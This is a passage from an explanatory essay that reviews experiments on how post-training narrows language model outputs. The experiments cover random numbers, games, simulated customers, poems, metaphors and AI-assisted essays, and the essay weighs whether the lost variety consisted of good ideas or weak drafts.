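How well this works depends on how she asks. If she writes "give me another" in the same conversation, the first answer is in the model's context, so the model can avoid repeating it. If she starts a new conversation, or someone else sends the same request, the model has no record of the first answer and draws from the same distribution. As in rejection sampling, the average number of fresh attempts needed to get a different answer is one divided by the other answers' combined probability.

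In the earlier example, suppression left answer A with 64% of the acceptable outputs, so getting a different good answer would take about three attempts on average. After training on a slight preference for A, its share was 93%, and a different good answer would take about 14 attempts. At 99% it would take 100, far more than most people will try.

Asking for something unusual helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their test on twelve topics with reworded prompts. In one, they told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Each request began a new conversation, so a follow-up in the same conversation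 might work better.

How much a user loses by getting a near-copy depends on the kind of request. Someone who asks the Wimbledon question again and gets Djokovic again still has a correct answer. A school that asks for another fundraiser and gets a biscuit stall gains £100 instead of £600. Ann, who has just read Z and hated it, gets Z again with the names changed and hates that too. She also can't know that the model could have written Y, so she may reasonably conclude that it can't write anything she would like.

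## What experiments on stories, poems and idea generation show

Ann's complaint depends on her taste, so a defender of narrow outputs can always answer that most readers liked the usual story. That defense doesn't work when the task is to choose at random. If someone asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all eleven numbers are acceptable, and the task requires each to come up about equally often.

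### Numbers and games

West and Potts tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each with Meta's own post-trained version and with Tülu versions taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation, and at the end of training. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. On a standard statistical measure, the base models' answers deviated somewhat from an even spread, and the post-trained models' answers deviated roughly ten times as much or more. Meta's post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but much less strongly, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

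Quality control can't explain any of the narrowing that West and Potts measured, because they compared only good answers. They discarded answers that broke the format, which were a small fraction of each model's output.

Preference training could easily add to such a bias. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) report that a reward model scored "42" at 0.35 and "6" at −0.25 as answers to a request to pick a number from 1 to 100. Under the tilting formula with a $\beta$ of 0.1, training on those scores would multiply the odds of 42 relative to 6 by about 400.

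West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers in one response. All the models' totals became more even, and the larger Tülu models came closer to an even spread than their base model did. But the post-trained models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. For every post-trained model, the most common number of repeats was zero. Avoiding repeats is useful in a list of ten fundraising ideas, but it makes a list of numbers less random.

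In games, predictability has a price. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and always played the counter to the likeliest one. The model's chance of losing a round is then

$$P(\text{loss}) = \max_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of move $m$. It can't go below one third, which a player achieves only by choosing evenly. In the other game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the likeliest one.

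| | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (8B / 70B) | Hiding game, rounds won (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 / 0 | 86% / 86% |
| Base | −22 / −15 | 67% / 76% |
| Tülu, after fine-tuning | −25 / −21 | 41% / 53% |
| Tülu, after preference optimisation | −35 / −34 | 25% / 35% |
| Tülu, full training | −40 / −34 | 22% / 33% |
| Meta's post-trained model | −37 / −50 | 44% / 31% |

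The scores are wins minus losses, in percentage points. The base models did best in every column, and the fine-tuned Tülu models came second in three of the four. Real opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so the scores describe a worst case. West and Potts add that a model that bluffs poorly may even be safer, because people often use such strategies in competitive and deceptive settings.

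### Invented customers

Some writing tasks also require outputs to vary in a particular way. A company that rehearses with simulated customers needs them to differ as its real customers do. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) generated 100 customers with the base version of Llama 2 7B and 100 with the post-trained version, one at a time. Each customer had a name, age, nationality and personality type, and a review of an imaginary coffee machine. The post-trained model's customers were more alike than the base model's, and their reviews were more repetitive.

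The post-trained model's less varied customers count against it, though less clearly than the random numbers do. The test compared the two models only with each other, and the base model's customers could be more varied without being more like real ones. Mohammadi also had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, and the base model's continuations again varied more. Hopper was a real computer scientist, so some of that variety may have been false claims about her life, which an assistant should leave out.

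### A poetry contest

Poems have no correct answer and no correct distribution of outputs. West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday topics. Each of three models wrote five poems on each of four topics. People compared pairs of poems and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred.

| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
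|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's post-trained model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full training | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all the poems had been equally original, a given model would have won all four originality contests about once in 81 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The individual winners are less certain, because each contest had 60 comparisons among 15 poems and each poem appeared in only about eight.

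The harder problem is that a poem can be original without being good. The line "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", from one of the base model's coffee poems, is unexpected, but a clumsy poem can be unexpected too. The judges rated originality separately from quality, so the contest can't show whether post-training removed good poems or weak drafts. Originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest one (0.34).

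The preference results suggest that the base model's poems were worse on average but occasionally very good. Their median rank was 10.5 out of 15, but one poem ranked first on its topic. This pattern would support the critics' case about rare excellent outputs if it held in more than one contest.

### Are base models already alike?

All these comparisons attribute the sameness to post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) later questioned this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, where they argue that models learn their most common answers from the original training text, and that post-training reveals and amplifies them.

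The researchers first compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models at successive stages of post-training. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The requests that produced the most uniform answers were the same at every stage. Because the comparison included no base model, it can't show whether the answers were already this similar before fine-tuning.

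To separate those possibilities, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that showed only the form of an answer. The 30 metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images the researchers expected the model to use for those topics. The model still favoured a particular image for each topic except hope.

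They then added one example for each topic and checked whether the model adopted it. When the example used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. Examples comparing time to a sandwich or language to a potluck had no effect.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen a model's existing preference but not create a new one. Their follow-up weakens that claim, because the model learned an odd metaphor for time from just five to seven copies. Real training sets can contain far more repetition, as did the 3,053 stories that led one model to write often about lighthouses and people called Elias. Claude also wrote the example metaphors, so even those that showed only the form may have passed on some of an assistant's style.

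The most direct evidence comes from base models with no extra training. Fortier and colleagues asked three of them to complete a metaphor. The completions varied after a plain introduction ("Here is a metaphor about time"), with images that included a rubber band and a worm. Placing three well-known metaphors before the request made the completions more alike, as did adding the words "Sure! Happy to help." The table shows each model's most common image after those words, with its share of 100 attempts.

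| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Time is the most extreme of the five topics. On the other four, the most common answer has an average share of about 34%, which leaves a good deal of variety. The most common answers also depend on the prompt, since examples about nature moved the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. Metaphors on five topics are a narrow basis for a claim about stories or advice.

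In the terms used for the swimming question, the result means that a base model can already contain a narrow kind of document, the helpful reply, and that a few words are enough to select it. Critics then can't blame preference votes or reinforcement learning for all the sameness, and switching to a base model helps only if the prompt avoids sounding like an assistant. But the result doesn't help defenders much either. A model that moves from the plain completions to the helpful reply loses the rubber band metaphor because it has changed genre, and nobody has shown that the metaphor was bad.

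Some of the sameness in recent base models may come from the post-training of earlier models. Web text now includes a great deal of chatbot writing, so base models may have learned the narrow genre of the helpful reply partly from that writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge.

### When writers choose what to keep

An older experiment comes closest to testing whether a base model's extra variety consists of good ideas or weak drafts, because human writers decided which of the model's suggestions to keep. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced freelancers to write short essays on ten questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. Each writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with a version of InstructGPT, and some did further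 rounds. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. The researchers collected 100 essays of each kind.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 (base) | With InstructGPT (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help that led to an accepted suggestion | n/a | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Share of the text from the model | n/a | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Similarity between essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
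| Share of main points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Depth of discussion, as rated by people | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written with GPT-3 or by people alone, and the latter two groups didn't differ reliably in similarity. The increase in similarity with InstructGPT was only about 8%. The row on distinct points uses the cutoff that gave the widest gap, but the gap was in the same direction at all four cutoffs.

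The narrowing came from the model's contributions. The points from InstructGPT resembled each other more than those from GPT-3 did, while the points the writers supplied themselves were no more alike with one model than with the other. The writers had accepted the points from both models, so this narrowing remained even after a person had checked the quality.

The nearly equal acceptance rates don't show that GPT-3's suggestions were as good as InstructGPT's, because a writer needed only one usable suggestion out of five. If each suggestion is usable with probability $u$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is usable is $1 - (1-u)^5$, which reaches 71% when $u$ is 0.22. If the five were exact copies, $u$ would have to be 0.71 for the same chance. InstructGPT's suggestions resembled each other more (0.20 on a scale of overlap, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's), so its typical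 suggestion may well have been better.

Both sides could therefore be right about these suggestions. Most of GPT-3's may have been weak, as defenders would expect, but the good ones may still have been more varied, as critics would expect. The weak ones did no harm because writers could glance at five options and skip them. Choosing was easy here because each suggestion was only about a sentence long and continued the writer's own text, so there was little doubt about what kind of document it belonged to.

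There is little evidence on quality. Padmakumar and He had people rate only ten essays of each kind and found no clear difference. If we assume that ratings typically vary by 0.8 points, a comparison that small can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Both models in the study are also long out of date.

### One writer and many

Other experiments compare people who have an AI assistant with people who don't. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recounts the best-known one, by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which AI-generated story ideas raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes similar results from other studies, including three by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as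 essays by GPT-4.

Whether anyone has lost something depends on who is looking. Suppose many users ask the same model for an idea, and idea $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$. The chance that two of them get the same one is

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model writes "time is a river" with a probability of 0.87, two users both get it about 76% of the time. At 0.20, both get it 4% of the time. Someone who needs one metaphor and never sees the other user's is no worse off at 0.87, as long as the river metaphor is as good as the alternatives. But a teacher with 30 pupils who all used the model would read about 26 river metaphors. The pupils may be worse off too, because an image that looks good alone looks stale when most of the class has used it.

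This collective loss is real, but post-training may not be its cause. Unlike Padmakumar and He's study, none of these experiments gave some writers a base model, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of everyone consulting the same source. A study of chess, where the AI programs aren't language models trained to please raters, suggests that consulting the same source can make people more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Riedl and Bogert examined 52,000 players who used AI analysis. The feedback improved their play, but the players converged on similar openings.

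AI help also doesn't always improve individual work in the same way. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) write in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that it reliably makes individual ideas more novel but makes the collection less varied. However, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a public problem-solving contest in which people working alone produced more novel solutions, while people working with AI produced more feasible and valuable ones. Defenders of the quality-control view could cite that contest as an example of the trade-off they have in mind, with fewer surprising ideas but more that work.

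Youngblood and colleagues also say that collective narrowing isn't inevitable, and the GPT-3 essays are an early example of it not happening. It's uncertain how widely this holds. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier experiments cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

### Differences that people notice

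Jain and colleagues define diversity by whether a user would find two responses meaningfully different, which depends on the task. For a maths problem, they count a different method but not a different final answer. A story needs a new plot or setting, rather than a few new adjectives, to count as different.

They tested this definition with 22 people who judged 105 pairs of GPT-4o's responses. Half the people used their own sense of a meaningful difference, and half followed the definition for the task. The majority verdicts of the two groups agreed closely (a correlation of 0.90). Model judges that followed the definitions also matched people better overall (correlations of 0.90–0.94) than a general measure of meaning did (0.78).

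On creative writing, however, the task-specific approach mostly loses its advantage. The three model judges scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, against 0.79 for the general measure. People also agreed with each other least on these pairs. There were only 15 pairs of creative texts, so the ranking of the measures could easily change. The task-specific approach is therefore best supported for requests with fairly clear answers, where narrowing is least disputed.

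Jain and colleagues then asked five post-trained models for five responses to each of 344 prompts. Instructions that named the relevant kind of difference, such as tone, genre or point of view for a story, produced more meaningful variety than a general request for something different. For GPT-4o, quality hardly fell. Post-trained models can therefore still produce different stories when told how the stories should differ, which suggests that part of the loss of variety is a change in their default behavior. When given a general request for variety on factual questions with one correct answer, the models gave about two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong.

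Model judges graded each response against a checklist, which limits the claim about quality. One checklist for a four-line love poem asked only whether the response was a poem, expressed love and had four lines, so a dull poem could pass. The result shows that responses can be more varied and still acceptable, which fits the threshold version of the quality-control argument, but it doesn't show that the new poems were as good as the model's usual one. And since every model tested was post-trained, it doesn't show what the base models could produce.

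### Results that would embarrass each side

A larger version of Padmakumar and He's experiment could test both sides' claims. Writers would use current base and post-trained models, and readers would rate every essay or story without knowing which model was used. If the work written with the base model were just as good and clearly more varied, defenders of post-training could no longer say that the missing variety was mostly weak drafts, at least where a person chooses what to keep. If that work were worse, or if its extra variety disappeared once readers had set aside the bad pieces, critics would have to give up the claim that post-training discards good ideas along with the bad.

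The random-number test counts against the claim that post-training removes *only* bad outputs, but it can't refute the weaker claim that post-training removes mainly bad outputs for the requests people usually make.

An extension of Fortier and colleagues' work could provide stronger evidence against the claim that post-training causes the sameness. A base model would receive only the opening words of a story, with no helpful phrases or famous examples, and readers would discard the incoherent continuations. If the woman in the remaining stories were nearly always called Elara, the sameness would have been there before assistant training.
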